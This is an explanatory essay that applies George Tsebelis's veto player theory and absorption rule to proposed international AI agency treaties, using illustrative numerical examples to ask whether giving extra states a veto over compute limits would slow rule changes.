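# Would Extra Vetoes Slow an International AI Agency? The Absorption Rule and Veto Holders Beyond the United States and China

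## Who could block a rule change in an AI agency

Veto player theory is a political science theory of how easily governments and organisations can change their rules. The political scientist George Tsebelis introduced it in 1995 as a single way to compare presidential and parliamentary systems, two-party and multiparty systems, and the European Union, which fits none of the usual categories. For each system, he asks which people or bodies must agree to a rule change and how far apart their preferences are.

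The same questions apply to an international agency for artificial intelligence (AI). No such agency exists, but researchers have drafted treaties that would create one, with power to limit how much computing anyone may use to train an AI system. Under one of these drafts, the United States and China could each block a change to the limits. If other powers joined them, such as the European Union, Russia and India, each might ask for the same right. Under the absorption rule, a result in Tsebelis's theory, some added vetoes make no difference to how quickly the agency can act.

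### Vetoes, ideal points and room for change

A veto holder, which Tsebelis calls a "veto player", is a person, state or body whose agreement is necessary to change a rule. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, counts one in Greece, where a vote of parliament is enough to change a law, and three in the United States, where the House, the Senate and the President must all agree unless two-thirds of both houses override the President's veto. The status quo is the rule that stays in force if the veto holders don't agree to change it. Each veto holder has an ideal point, the policy it likes best, and the theory assumes that it prefers whichever of two policies is nearer to that point.

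Ana and Ben, for example, share a flat, and neither may change the thermostat without the other's consent. It is set to 16 degrees, but Ana prefers 19 and Ben prefers 22. Ana will accept any setting closer to 19 than 16 is, which means anything above 16 and below 22. By the same rule, Ben will accept anything above 16 and below 28. Both accept the settings between 16 and 22, and this range is their room for change, technically called the winset of the status quo.

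If the thermostat is at 20, Ana wants it lower and Ben wants it higher, so there is no room for change. The same is true of every setting from 19 to 22. These settings make up the unanimity core, the policies that the veto holders cannot all agree to leave. If Ana and Ben also had to agree on how many hours a day the heating runs, the core would be the straight line between their ideal points on a plane, provided both gave the two questions equal weight. With three people it would be a triangle.

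Policy stability is the difficulty of changing the status quo, and it rises as the room for change shrinks. It depends on what the veto holders want as well as how many there are. With the thermostat at 23, Ana and Ben can agree on anything between 21 and 23. If Ben's favourite temperature were 25 instead of 22, the two of them could agree on nothing. Reading notes on Tsebelis's work at adambrown.info call a smaller winset and a larger core "essentially the same thing". That is nearly right, but the core depends only on what the veto holders want, while the winset, or room for change, also depends on the status quo.

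Whoever makes the proposal has some power too. If Ana may make Ben a take-it-or-leave-it offer when the thermostat is at 16, she will propose 19, and he will accept because he prefers 19 to 16. If Ben makes the offer, he can get very nearly 22. In *Veto Players*, Tsebelis (2002) calls the person who makes such offers the agenda setter, and points out that the role matters less as the room for change shrinks, and not at all when there is none.

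The model leaves out bargains across issues, though Ben could agree to a cold flat if Ana promised him the larger bedroom. Tsebelis grants that such deals happen but excludes them because, once a theory allows them, nearly every outcome becomes acceptable to somebody and systematic prediction is impossible. He also doesn't call stability good or bad in itself, since whether people want a rule to be hard to change depends on whether they like it.

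### The two vetoes in the MIRI draft

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, would most likely end in catastrophe if anyone built it with present methods. In November 2025 its Technical Governance Team published the full text of a possible agreement to prevent this, with a commentary on each article. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes to limit AI mainly by limiting the computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. Training above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. That is slightly less than was used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025. Training between 10²²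 and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Any group of chips more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility.

The team presents these figures as best guesses that need further study, so a working agency would have to revise them. Two bodies have the power to do so. A Coalition Technical Body, led by a Director-General, proposes changes to the technical rules. An Executive Council, whose initial members are the United States and China, sits above it. The council acts only by consensus, so a proposal fails if its members cannot agree. Any one member can also veto the technical body's decisions.

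Suppose two members each hold a veto over the compute ceiling, which stands at 10²⁴ FLOP, and each judges a proposal by how many powers of ten separate it from the ceiling they prefer. If one prefers 10²³ and the other 10²⁵, any change would move the ceiling further from what one of them wants, and that member would veto it. In Tsebelis's terms, the status quo lies in the unanimity core. If they instead preferred 10²² and 10²³, they could agree on any ceiling from 10²² up to the present one.

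However, a fixed ceiling weakens as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen threefold each year. At that pace, after a little over two years, a limit of 10²⁴ would permit models as capable as 10²⁵ would have permitted at the start. In the first of the invented cases, the limit would then be as permissive as the laxer member had originally wanted. If capability is what the two members care about, both would want a lower limit from then on, and the deadlocked council could again agree on a change. The draft bans research into better training methods, partly to prevent this weakening, though Scher and colleagues allow that some progress may still occur.

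If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General may immediately change the training limits, the size of the chip clusters subject to monitoring, or the boundaries of forbidden research. To last longer than thirty days, the change needs the council's approval, which any member can refuse.

Under the thirty-day rule, an emergency cut applies immediately but lapses without the veto holders' acceptance. Suppose a test of a new model alarms the technical body and the Director-General cuts the ceiling from 10²⁴ to 10²³. On day thirty-one, the old ceiling returns unless the United States and China have both accepted the cut. The status quo in the council's vote is therefore the old limit, even though the stricter one has been in force for a month. Tsebelis remarks that "default outcome" would be the more exact term, and it is clearer here because the old limit is no longer the one in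 force. An added veto holder would be one more government able to let the cut lapse. It would not delay the cut itself, unless the general veto over the technical body's decisions also applies during the thirty days, which the wording leaves somewhat unclear.

Amendments to the main text also take effect by consensus of the council. Other parties to the agreement may make recommendations, which the council must consider but need not adopt. A country outside the council therefore has no veto over any rule. Its remaining protection is the right to withdraw on twelve months' notice, but a departing state must give up its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, or make them unusable.

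Besides their seats on the council, the United States and China each have a veto over training runs between the two thresholds, which the draft assigns to them by name. Every such run needs written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both physically present at the facility. A state that joined the council later would gain a veto over the rules, but not over individual training runs unless the members also amended the article that names the two countries.

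### How many should have to agree

Scher and colleagues expect that the council may grow to include states with significant power or particular leverage over AI development, and they leave the choice of members to negotiation. They observe that the permanent members of the UN Security Council, along with other countries of great economic or military weight, will join the agreement only if it suits their security and economic interests. The council may also invite selected parties to its deliberations, where they can see sensitive information and take part in the debate but have no vote.

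The same paper qualifies this openness, stating that the agreement is most responsive and flexible when few parties have to consent to a modification. In MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026, the council consists "initially and perhaps ultimately" of the two founders.

Extra vetoes do tend to make an agency's rules harder to change. A new veto holder can never widen the range of possible changes, because the original members must still accept every change. Whether it narrows that range depends on what the new member wants. Tsebelis warns that counting veto players "may be misleading", since many of them may be absorbed, meaning that their wishes lie among those of the others and they block nothing the others would have agreed on. A council of five veto holders could therefore be exactly as flexible as a council of two, or it could be paralysed.

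Scher and colleagues want flexibility, but in their notes on amendments they also count the need for consensus as an advantage, because it protects the agreement against short-term pressure to relax its limits. However, a member that can block a hasty loosening can also block an urgent tightening. Since the limits weaken with time if research continues, a deadlock would tend to favour whoever wants them weak.

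States have their own reasons to insist on a veto. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures*, a January 2026 research note, explains that unanimity makes it easy to persuade states to join but hard to decide anything afterwards, while majority voting does the reverse. Forethought, a research organisation, calls the note rough and says it took about twenty hours, so it is more a guide to the literature than evidence in itself. One study it reports, by Blake and Payton, covers around 300 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1944 and 2005 and finds that unanimity is more common among small organisations and those concerned with security. An AI agency run by two rivals would be both small and concerned with security.

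### A council without vetoes

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* appears on the companion website to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues for halting the development of superintelligence. Much of its wording matches the MIRI draft, including the ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP and the Director-General's thirty days, but its council is quite different. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council sit on it with ten others, whom the parties elect for two-year terms with regard to geographic balance, and each of the fifteen members has one vote.

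Most decisions need a simple majority. Appointing or recalling the Director-General takes two-thirds, as does granting an exemption from the training limits for something like medical technology. An emergency change lasts thirty days, after which the members try for consensus and vote if they have not reached it within 24 hours. A majority of those present and voting is enough to keep the change, which means eight votes if all fifteen members vote and six if only the quorum of ten does.

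No member of this council has a veto over the technical rules. The United States and China could both vote against a stricter limit and lose. In Tsebelis's terms, the council is a single collective veto player, and its members are not veto players individually, because a majority can form without any one of them. Tsebelis uses the European Union to show how majority voting makes rules easier to change. The Single European Act, in force from 1987, moved the Council of Ministers from unanimity, which gave every government a veto, to qualified majority voting. Hundreds of pieces of legislation followed, and the single market was complete within five years.

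The comparison with the MIRI council is less simple because the membership changes along with the voting rule. Moving from unanimity to majority voting among the same members can only increase the room for change. But a new limit that Washington and Beijing both wanted would pass at once in a council of two, while in a council of fifteen it would have two certain votes and need up to six more. So the fifteen-seat council could adopt rules that both powers oppose, and could reject rules that both want. This is probably the strongest reason to doubt that either would agree to such a council.

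Vetoes also return when parties want to amend the treaty text. Under the If Anyone Builds It draft, a third of the parties must support an amendment before formal consideration begins, and then every party must accept it. If the council recommends the change, silence counts as consent, but a single rejection within 90 days still blocks it. This procedure covers changes to the purposes of the articles and to the voting rules. With 150 parties, any of the 150 could veto such a change, compared with two under the MIRI draft.

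Neither text is close to adoption, and Scher and colleagues say the political will for theirs does not exist. The two-member council is still more useful for thinking about added vetoes, because it starts with the two states any agreement would need in order to work and allows others to join. Suppose the council exists, both founders have kept their vetoes, and the European Union, Russia and India each ask for one on the same terms. Would a third, fourth or fifth veto narrow what the agency can change?

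## The absorption rule and the argument built on it

Under the absorption rule, whether extra vetoes would slow the agency depends on where the new veto holders' ideal points lie. Tsebelis first stated the rule in 1995 in a much narrower form, for counting chambers of parliament, and broadened it over the next seven years.

### From counting chambers to a general rule

When both chambers of a parliament must pass a law, each ordinarily counts as a veto player. In Italy and Belgium, however, the upper chamber had become a political copy of the lower one, so it would pass whatever the lower one passed. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, proposed counting two such chambers as one veto player. This original absorption rule covered only veto players who wanted the same things.

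Germany is a harder case. Its upper chamber, the Bundesrat, consists of delegates from the state governments. When the parties that govern the country also control the Bundesrat, its veto adds nothing to theirs, but when the opposition controls it, it is an additional veto player. Merkel (2003), in *Institutions and Reform Policy*, tried to apply this to Gerhard Schröder's first government, a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens. Between February 1999 and April 2002, neither side could rely on a majority in the Bundesrat. For most of that time, 18 of its 69 votes belonged to states where the Social Democrats governed with a party from the national opposition. These state coalitions had agreed to abstain whenever they disagreed, and since a bill needs yes votes from a majority of the chamber, abstaining had the same effect as voting no. Merkel concludes that nobody can tell in advance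 whether the Bundesrat is an actual veto player without looking at its majorities at the time. An AI council would raise the same difficulty, because a treaty can settle who holds a veto, but whether the veto matters depends on positions that may be hard to determine.

Tsebelis next included veto players who want different things, a step he credits to an article he published in 1999. Suppose three parties' positions lie on a line, with party 2 between parties 1 and 3. If parties 1 and 3 already have vetoes, giving one to party 2 changes nothing, because any change that suits both of them suits party 2 as well. Tsebelis calls party 2 a "mute" veto player. Under the 1995 version of the rule, it would have counted as a third veto player. In 2000 he extended the rule to any number of issues. A new veto player has no effect if its ideal point lies in the unanimity core of the existing veto players,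 which he calls the Pareto set.

He illustrates the rule with the French presidency. A French president can refuse to sign ordinances, which the government issues itself, but cannot veto laws that parliament passes. When the president and the parliamentary majority belong to the same camp, it makes little difference which form the government uses. When President Mitterrand, a Socialist, had to work with a right-wing majority, he refused to sign its ordinances, so the majority had to bring the same measures to parliament as ordinary bills. His legal power was the same as under a friendly majority, and only his political distance from the government had changed.

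But a veto player isn't absorbed just because it is close to the others. After the 1992 election, the Democrats held the US presidency and both houses of Congress. In his 1995 article, Tsebelis argued that the three should count as one veto player on at least some issues, and he reported early signs that the deadlock was over. President Clinton's plan to reform health care then failed. In 2000, Tsebelis described the same three in that period as close together but not identical, and placed the status quo on health care inside the triangle between them, where only small changes were possible. He also took account of the Senate's debate rules, under which a major bill needs 60 of 100 votes and so, in practice, some support from both parties. If three bodies controlled by one party can still get in each other's way, a military ally of the United States could easily get in its way on an AI council.

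Tsebelis states the absorption rule most plainly in his 2002 book, writing that the number of veto players is in effect "reduced if one of them is located 'among' the others". More formally, a new veto player has no effect on policy stability if its ideal point lies within the unanimity core of the existing ones. The book's quasi-equivalence rule is that a new veto player leaves the room for change intact under every possible status quo if and only if its ideal point lies inside that core.

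### Why the rule holds

The proof in the 2000 article is short. Tsebelis thanks Macartan Humphreys, another political scientist, for it and says that his own was much longer. Humphreys's proof works by contradiction, starting from the assumption that the rule is false and that a newcomer inside the core blocks something.

If so, there must be a proposal that every existing veto holder prefers to the status quo but the newcomer rejects. On a graph with one issue along each axis, the status quo and the proposal are two points. A dividing line crosses the segment between them at its midpoint, at right angles. Every point on one side of this line is nearer to the proposal, and every point on the other side is nearer to the status quo.

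Each veto holder prefers whichever policy is nearer to its ideal point. All the existing veto holders prefer the proposal, so their ideal points are on the proposal's side of the dividing line. The newcomer prefers the status quo, so its ideal point is on the other side.

With three existing veto holders, the core is the triangle between their ideal points. If a newcomer inside this triangle were the only one to reject a proposal, a straight line would separate its ideal point from the other three. But when all the corners of a triangle are on one side of a line, the whole triangle is on that side, so the newcomer would have to be outside the core. No such proposal can therefore exist. With three issues, the line becomes a flat surface and the argument is the same.

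This proves that a newcomer inside the core is harmless. The quasi-equivalence rule adds that a newcomer outside the core does some harm. A similar drawing proves this. If the newcomer's ideal point is outside the core, some straight line separates it from the whole core. When the status quo is on the newcomer's side of that line and the proposal is its mirror image across the line, all the existing veto holders are nearer to the proposal and the newcomer is nearer to the status quo, so only the newcomer vetoes the proposal.

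That shows only that an outsider blocks something under at least one status quo. Its veto may still have no effect under the rule in force.

Both halves of the argument treat each veto holder as a single point, which simplifies a body such as the European Union, whose members disagree with one another. Tsebelis finds that a large body deciding by majority behaves almost like one player at its centre, but accepts a slightly wider range of changes than a single player would, because different majorities can form inside it.

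### A third veto over a compute cap

Suppose a council decides only one thing, the cap on how much computation anyone may use to train an AI system. As before, the members judge caps by powers of ten, so a cap of 26 means 10²⁶ FLOP and is a hundred times looser than a cap of 24. In this example, the United States wants a cap of 26 and China wants 24. These numbers and the newcomers' numbers below are invented and imply nothing about the real governments.

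If the present cap is 29, the United States will accept any new cap between 23 and 29, and China any between 19 and 29. Their shared room for change is therefore between 23 and 29. The table shows the room for change under three present caps, first for the two founders alone and then with one newcomer who also has a veto.

| Newcomer's ideal cap | Room if the cap is now 29 | Room if the cap is now 27 | Room if the cap is now 23 |
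|---|---|---|---|
| No newcomer | 23 to 29 | 25 to 27 | 23 to 25 |
| 25 | 23 to 29 | 25 to 27 | 23 to 25 |
| 28 | 27 to 29 | None | 23 to 25 |
| 22 | 23 to 29 | 25 to 27 | None |

The newcomer at 25 lies between the founders, so it changes nothing in any column. If the present cap were between 24 and 26, the founders could not agree on any change to it, and no newcomer could make agreement any harder. The ceiling of 10²⁴ in the MIRI draft would be such a case if these were the founders' real preferences.

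The newcomer, at 28, wants a looser cap than either founder. When the present cap is 29, it will accept a cut to anything above 27 but refuse the deeper cuts that the founders could have made without it. When the present cap is 27, the founders want to lower it and the newcomer wants to raise it, so the cap stays where it is. When the present cap is 23, everyone wants it higher. As the proposals rise, China objects first, at 25, so the newcomer's veto has no effect.

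The newcomer at 22 has the opposite effect. It wants a lower cap than the founders do, so it never blocks tightening from 29 or 27, but it blocks any loosening of a cap of 23.

On a single issue, therefore, a veto holder that wants laxer limits than both founders can slow tightening but not loosening, and one that wants stricter limits than both can slow loosening but not tightening. Because a fixed cap weakens as training methods improve, an AI agency's council would probably need to tighten limits more often than loosen them. A lax newcomer might slow that tightening every time, while a strict one rarely would.

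The damage an outsider does also depends on how far its preferred cap is from the founders'. The newcomer at 28 is two powers of ten above the United States. If the present cap is 29, adding the newcomer raises the lower limit of the acceptable range from 23 to 27, a loss of four powers of ten. The loss would be the same if the present cap were 35, but the founders' range would have been 17 to 35, so it would matter much less. An outsider does the most damage when the present cap is close to the one it wants.

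The newcomer can also change what the council adopts when agreement is still possible. With the cap at 29 and no newcomer, the United States could propose its favourite, 26, and China would accept. If China proposed instead, it could get 24. Once the newcomer at 28 has a veto, neither founder can get a cap below about 27, which is ten times looser than the American ideal and a thousand times looser than the Chinese one. It also no longer matters which founder proposes, because both would choose the lowest cap the newcomer will accept.

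On a single issue, only the strictest and the laxest members matter, however many there are. If the newcomer at 28 already has a veto, giving one to another government at 27 doesn't narrow the room for agreement any further, though it would have if that government had joined alone. So it isn't possible to work out the effects of a European, a Russian and an Indian veto separately and add them up.

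National governments have had the same problem. The French Socialists shared power with the Communists from 1981 to 1984, and Tsebelis reports that the two parties could not agree on policy changes. The Socialists had to get rid of the Communists before they could enact an austerity programme. Removing a member from an AI council would be harder, particularly under a treaty that every council member must agree to amend.

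### The argument that extra vetoes would be symbolic

The founders might worry that a council of five could never decide anything. The absorption rule suggests a reply, which is that vetoes for the European Union, Russia and India would give the three a visible share in the agency and cost the founders nothing. It rests on four premises:

1. The ideal points of the European Union, Russia and India lie inside the unanimity core of the United States and China.
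2. All five members weigh the issues alike.
3. Their positions stay where they are.
4. They use their vetoes only on the merits, so that each member accepts any change it prefers to the status quo.

If all four premises are true, extra vetoes would not slow the agency. The absorption rule applies to each newcomer in turn, and since none of them makes the core larger, the order in which they join doesn't matter. The five veto holders could therefore make exactly the same changes as the two, whatever the present rule is.

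Whether the newcomers lie inside the core is a difficult factual question. *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis* (Ganghof 2003), a literature review, lists specifying veto players' preferences among three problems that every empirical study of them faces. No such treaty exists, and no government has published its ideal compute cap for one, so the evidence has to come from how governments vote and what they sign.

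Whether a newcomer's veto matters depends as much on the size of the core as on what the newcomer wants. If the United States and China both wanted a cap of exactly 25, the core would be a single point, and any newcomer that wanted something else would fall outside it. If one wanted 20 and the other 30, almost any newcomer would fall between them, but the founders could hardly change anything themselves. The argument is therefore most convincing for an agency that is already nearly stuck. If the founders came to agree closely and the agency could act quickly, more of the other vetoes would start to matter. On two issues, the core is only a line even if the founders disagree widely, so a newcomer is more likely to fall outside it than outside a range of caps.

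One step of the proof needs the premise about weights, because a single dividing line can sort all the veto holders only if they measure distance in the same way. They needn't care equally about every issue. If all five cared twice as much about the compute cap as about inspections, one could stretch the drawing to match and the proof would still work. But if one cared mostly about the cap and another mostly about inspections, each would need its own dividing line, and a newcomer between the founders could turn down a change that both founders wanted.

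Assuming that positions stay fixed makes the rule easier to apply, but taken strictly, the assumption makes the argument nearly empty. Koenig and Finke (2007) discuss the treaties of the European Union, which member states can change only by unanimity. They reason that rational negotiators will settle on something inside the core, and that the Treaty of Nice, then in force, probably lay inside the core of the fifteen members. By the same reasoning, the first cap that Washington and Beijing signed would probably lie between their ideal points. Tsebelis makes the related point that once parties commit to a coalition agreement, nobody can upset it as long as their ideal points stay the same. If positions never moved, the council would never change its cap, whether it had two vetoes or twenty, and the extra vetoes would be harmless only because there would be no changes to block.

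The argument is more interesting if the members' positions stay fixed while the cap's effect changes. Better training methods could effectively loosen the cap until even the laxer founder wanted it lower. A newcomer would then have something to block, but one whose position lay between the founders' would accept the cut. If the founders' views shifted over the same years, though, a newcomer that started inside the core might end up outside it.

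The last premise, that members use their vetoes only on the merits, is a claim about behaviour, so the geometry can neither support nor refute it. Suppose the newcomer at 25 has a veto, the cap is 29 and the founders propose 25. This is exactly what the newcomer wants, so under the absorption rule it accepts. But it could instead refuse until the founders lifted a trade sanction or sold it more chips. This is linkage, the use of a veto on one matter to win something on an unrelated one, and it is among the deals that Tsebelis leaves out of the theory.

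Still, a newcomer in this position would hurt itself by carrying out its threat. If the founders refused the concession and the newcomer blocked the change, the cap would stay at 29, four powers of ten from where the newcomer wanted it. A newcomer at 28 prefers 29 to 25, so it would lose nothing by refusing and could hold out for as long as it liked. The founders have better reason to doubt a threat from a member that shares their aims, at least when the present rule is bad for all of them. The threat becomes more believable the less the newcomer cares about the cap and the more it wants the concession.

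## When the agency decides more than one issue

An AI council would decide more than a compute cap. The MIRI draft also sets rules on chip clusters and research. When there are several issues, a council with only two veto holders is a special case. On a single issue, a third state's ideal point could easily fall between those of the two founders. On two issues, the core is only the line segment joining the founders' ideal points, and they absorb a third state only if its ideal point is exactly on that segment.

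Almost any third state would lie off the line, so the founders would nearly always lose something by giving it a veto. How much they lose depends mostly on how far the state is from the line.

### What a miss costs

Suppose the council decides both how strict the compute cap is and how much secrecy a state may keep about its data centres. A position is then a pair of numbers, with the cap first and secrecy second. Higher numbers mean a stricter cap or more secrecy, and zero is only a reference point. The United States is at (−3, 0) and China is at (3, 0), so they disagree about the cap and agree about secrecy. As before, the numbers are illustrative.

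The present rule, (0, 4), allows far more secrecy than either founder wants. By Pythagoras's theorem, it is 5 steps from each founder's ideal point, since 3² + 4² = 5². Each founder will therefore accept any rule less than 5 steps from its ideal point. These rules fill two circles, and the founders' room for change is the area where the circles overlap, a pointed oval 8 steps tall and 4 steps wide. If the cap stays at 0, the founders can agree on any level of secrecy from 4 down to −4.

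A newcomer at (0, 1) is halfway between the founders on the cap but wants slightly more secrecy than they do. It is 3 steps from the present rule, so it will refuse any secrecy level below −2, and the founders' reach shrinks from 8 steps to 6. A newcomer at (0, 3) is only 1 step from the present rule, so it will refuse any level below 2, and the reach shrinks to 2 steps. The table shows how far the council can move secrecy, with the cap at 0, from the present rule and from one that allows far too little secrecy.

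| Newcomer's ideal point | Reach if the rule is now (0, 4) | Reach if the rule is now (0, −4) | Area of the unanimity core |
|---|---|---|---|
| No newcomer | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 6 | 8 | 3 |
| (0, 3) | 2 | 8 | 9 |

Neither newcomer slows the agency when the rule is (0, −4). Everyone wants more secrecy than that rule provides, and the newcomers want more than the founders do, so the founders are the first to object as the proposed level of secrecy rises. The newcomers' vetoes slow a move towards openness but not a move away from it, just as the lax newcomer's veto slows changes to the compute cap in only one direction.

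Starting from the rule at (0, 4), each newcomer's veto reduces how far the agency can move the rule by twice the newcomer's distance from the founders' line. The lax newcomer's veto over the compute cap had the same effect, with distance measured from the American ideal. If the present rule is closer to the line than the newcomer is, the veto takes away fewer steps, but the newcomer blocks any change.

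The reach measures the oval in only one direction. Measured by area, the newcomer at (0, 1) removes about a fifth of the founders' room for change, and the newcomer at (0, 3) removes nearly nine-tenths.

The nearer newcomer might not affect what the council adopts. If the United States could make a take-it-or-leave-it offer from the rule at (0, 4), it would propose a rule very close to (−2, 0), the nearest it can get to its ideal point with China's consent. The newcomer at (0, 1) would accept, because that rule is about 2.2 steps away and the present rule is 3. It would also accept China's best offer, near (2, 0). But the newcomer at (0, 3) would refuse both. With that newcomer on the council, the best rule the United States could get is roughly (−0.7, 2.3), which is more than three steps from its ideal point instead of one.

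A third veto also freezes some rules that the founders could have changed. With only the founders' vetoes, the frozen rules all lie on the line between them, which has no area. Adding the newcomer at (0, 1) turns this core into a triangle of 3 square units, and adding the one at (0, 3) makes it a triangle of 9. In the smaller triangle, the founders alone could have moved secrecy by less than 2 steps from any rule. In the larger one, they could have moved it by nearly 6 steps from some rules. A newcomer just off the founders' line does little harm, partly because its veto mostly blocks small changes.

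### Why later vetoes are easier to absorb

The ideal points of k veto holders span at most k − 1 dimensions. Two points can span a line, three a plane, and four a three-dimensional space. They span fewer dimensions if, for example, three of them lie on the same line.

A newcomer can be safely inside the core only if the core has as many dimensions as there are issues. With two issues, this takes at least three existing veto holders, so the fourth state is the first that could be absorbed without a coincidence. Tsebelis draws this case, with a fourth veto player inside the triangle of the other three. If the council decided three separate issues, as it might with training limits, cluster sizes and forbidden research, the fifth state would be the first that could be absorbed this way. Of the European Union, Russia and India, only the last to join could then be absorbed without a coincidence.

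The more issues there are, the longer this takes. Chen and Ordeshook's *Veto games* (1998) analyses committees that have as many members as issues, and whose members take turns proposing policies and must decide unanimously. The core of such a committee is always flat, because n points cannot span n dimensions, so any newcomer would almost certainly fall outside it. The same would be true of an agency with five members and five unrelated questions to settle.

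However, issues don't count separately if governments' positions on them move together. If every government that wanted a strict cap also wanted small clusters and wide research bans, in the same proportions, the three issues would amount to one.

A later veto reduces the room for change by less only because earlier vetoes have already reduced it. Suppose both newcomers in the example join the council. If the one at (0, 3) joins first, the reach from the rule at (0, 4) falls from 8 to 2. The newcomer at (0, 1) is then inside the resulting triangle, so its veto has no further effect. If they join in the opposite order, the reach falls from 8 to 6 and then to 2. The final reach is the same, but the second newcomer's veto appears to have no effect in the first case and to reduce the reach by 4 in the second. If the founders had to accept one distant state, they could therefore also give vetoes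 to nearer states on the same side without reducing the reach further.

States on opposite sides of the line don't absorb each other's effect in this way. With one newcomer at (0, 3) and another at (0, −3), the reach is 2 steps whether the present rule is (0, 4) or (0, −4). The council could then do little to correct either too much secrecy or too little.

### Members who care about different issues

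All of this assumes that every member gives the two issues equal weight. With equal weights, a newcomer at (0, 0), exactly halfway between the founders, is absorbed. But suppose it cares much more about the cap than about secrecy, so that it multiplies its squared distance from a rule on the cap by five before adding its squared distance on secrecy.

The present rule is again (0, 4), and the founders propose (1.9, 0). China strongly favors the proposal, which is only 1.1 steps from its ideal point. The United States barely accepts, since the proposal is 4.9 steps from its ideal point and the present rule is 5. For the newcomer, a lower score is better. The present rule scores 0 on the cap and 4² = 16 on secrecy, while the proposal scores 5 × 1.9² = 18.05 on the cap and 0 on secrecy. The newcomer therefore refuses a change that both founders want, even though its ideal point lies on the line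 between theirs.

This newcomer blocks only about 5 percent of the founders' room, all of it near the left and right edges of the oval, where one founder gains very little anyway. From this present rule, it would block nothing if it gave squared distance on the cap at most four times the weight of squared distance on secrecy. A much more lopsided member, for whom each step on the cap mattered as much as five steps on secrecy (a weight of 25), would block more than half of the founders' room.

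Unequal weights matter more when the founders have them. Suppose the United States is at (−2, −2), China is at (2, 2), and the present rule is (0, 0), exactly between them. If both weighed the issues equally, they could not agree on any change. But suppose the United States counts squared distance on the cap four times, and China does the same on secrecy. The present rule is then at a weighted squared distance of 20 from each founder. They could agree to move to (−1.2, 1.2), which reduces that distance to 12.8 for both, because the United States gets most of what it wants on the cap and China gets most of what it wants on secrecy.

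In this case, the founders' core changes from a straight line to a curve that bends away from the midpoint, towards the rules where each founder gets its way on the issue it cares about more. A newcomer at (0, 0) that weighs the issues equally already has the rule it wants, so it would veto the trade. Under the absorption rule, it should have been harmless because it is at the midpoint between the founders.

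According to Ganghof, Tsebelis's general claims depend on assuming equal weights and excluding side payments. Without equal weights, he writes, almost nothing general could be said about the importance of veto players, because even a large number of them could easily agree on a change if they cared about different issues. The founders could therefore trade across issues more often than the simple model suggests. But they couldn't tell which vetoes are harmless just from knowing what each state wants. They would also need to know how strongly each state feels about every issue, and governments have reasons to hide or exaggerate this in a negotiation.

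Even on a single issue, a newcomer whose favourite policy lies between the founders' can block a change they both accept, if it minds a miss on one side more than on the other. Miller (2017), in *Executive Veto Power and Constitutional Design*, notes that the usual preferences, in which a person always prefers the nearer of two policies, are a special case of single-peaked ones. A person with single-peaked preferences has one favourite policy and likes others less the further they are from it in either direction, but may mind a miss on one side more than an equal miss on the other. In the compute cap example, the founders want 26 and 24 and the present cap is 29. A newcomer that wants 25 might fear for its own AI industry and mind each step below 25 as much as five steps above it. It would then find a cap of 24 as bad as one of 30, and would refuse the cut from 29 to 24 that both founders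 would accept.

The effect of unequal weights also depends on whether the council votes on issues separately or as a package. Miller explains that the US Congress can pass provisions the President objects to by putting them in the same bill as provisions he strongly wants, because he must accept or reject the whole bill. Critics have proposed an item veto, which would let him reject parts of a bill. The founders of an AI council could use Congress's tactic on a newcomer by combining a cap it likes with inspections it doesn't.

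If the council voted on each issue separately, this tactic would fail, but the weights would no longer matter because each vote would concern only one issue. A newcomer would only have to be between the founders on each issue. With the founders at (−2, −2) and (2, 2), it could be anywhere in a square with an area of 16, provided it disliked deviations in either direction equally. However, the founders would lose their own trade. Moving the cap from 0 to −1.2 would make China worse off, and moving secrecy from 0 to 1.2 would make the United States worse off, so both votes would fail. Separate votes would absorb more newcomers mainly because the founders would deadlock more often. They also wouldn't help on an issue where the founders already agree. In the earlier example, both founders want secrecy at 0, so any newcomer that wants a different level is outside their range however the council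 votes.

### Whether one conflict explains most votes

A reasonable defence of the absorption argument is that distinct issues may still divide governments in the same way. If the rivalry between the United States and China determined most governments' positions on most questions, nearly all governments would be close to a single line, and a state between the two would almost be absorbed. In the two-issue example, a newcomer a quarter of a step from the founders' line would reduce their reach of 8 steps by at most half a step.

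The best evidence on this comes from the UN General Assembly, where every member state has one vote and governments take positions on many subjects each year. Bailey, Strezhnev and Voeten (2017), in *Estimating Dynamic State Preferences from United Nations Voting Data*, used these votes to estimate an ideal point for each state from 1946 to 2012, on a single scale that reflects attitudes to the liberal international order led by the United States. A state could appear to move on this scale when only the Assembly's agenda had changed, so they used the content of the resolutions to make the estimates comparable over time.

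The result comes from a model with only one scale, so it can't show whether a second is needed. *A two-dimensional analysis of seventy years of United Nations voting* (Bailey and Voeten, 2018) looked for a second dimension and found a stable one from the mid-1960s to the mid-1980s, a conflict between North and South (broadly, richer and poorer countries). The Non-Aligned Movement and the Group of 77, two large groupings of mostly developing countries, did much to create it through their power over the Assembly's agenda. Before and after that period, the second dimension was sometimes important but neither stable nor easy to interpret. Bailey and Voeten conclude that, for most purposes, using a single scale loses very little explanatory value.

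That supports the defence fairly well, but the North–South period shows how it could fail. For about twenty years, a state could be halfway along the main scale and still be far from others on a second question that came up regularly. The conflict also depended partly on who controlled the agenda. An AI council that spent its time on how to share the benefits of AI, or on who should pay for inspections, might well revive it. The council in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty*, with fifteen elected and permanent members, would give more states a chance to raise such questions than a council of two would.

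Bailey and Voeten also advise researchers studying a specific subject, such as arms control, to consider estimates made for that subject. Limits on computing power and inspections of data centres are closer to arms control than to the average UN resolution, so a state's place on the general scale is only a rough guide to the compute cap it would want.

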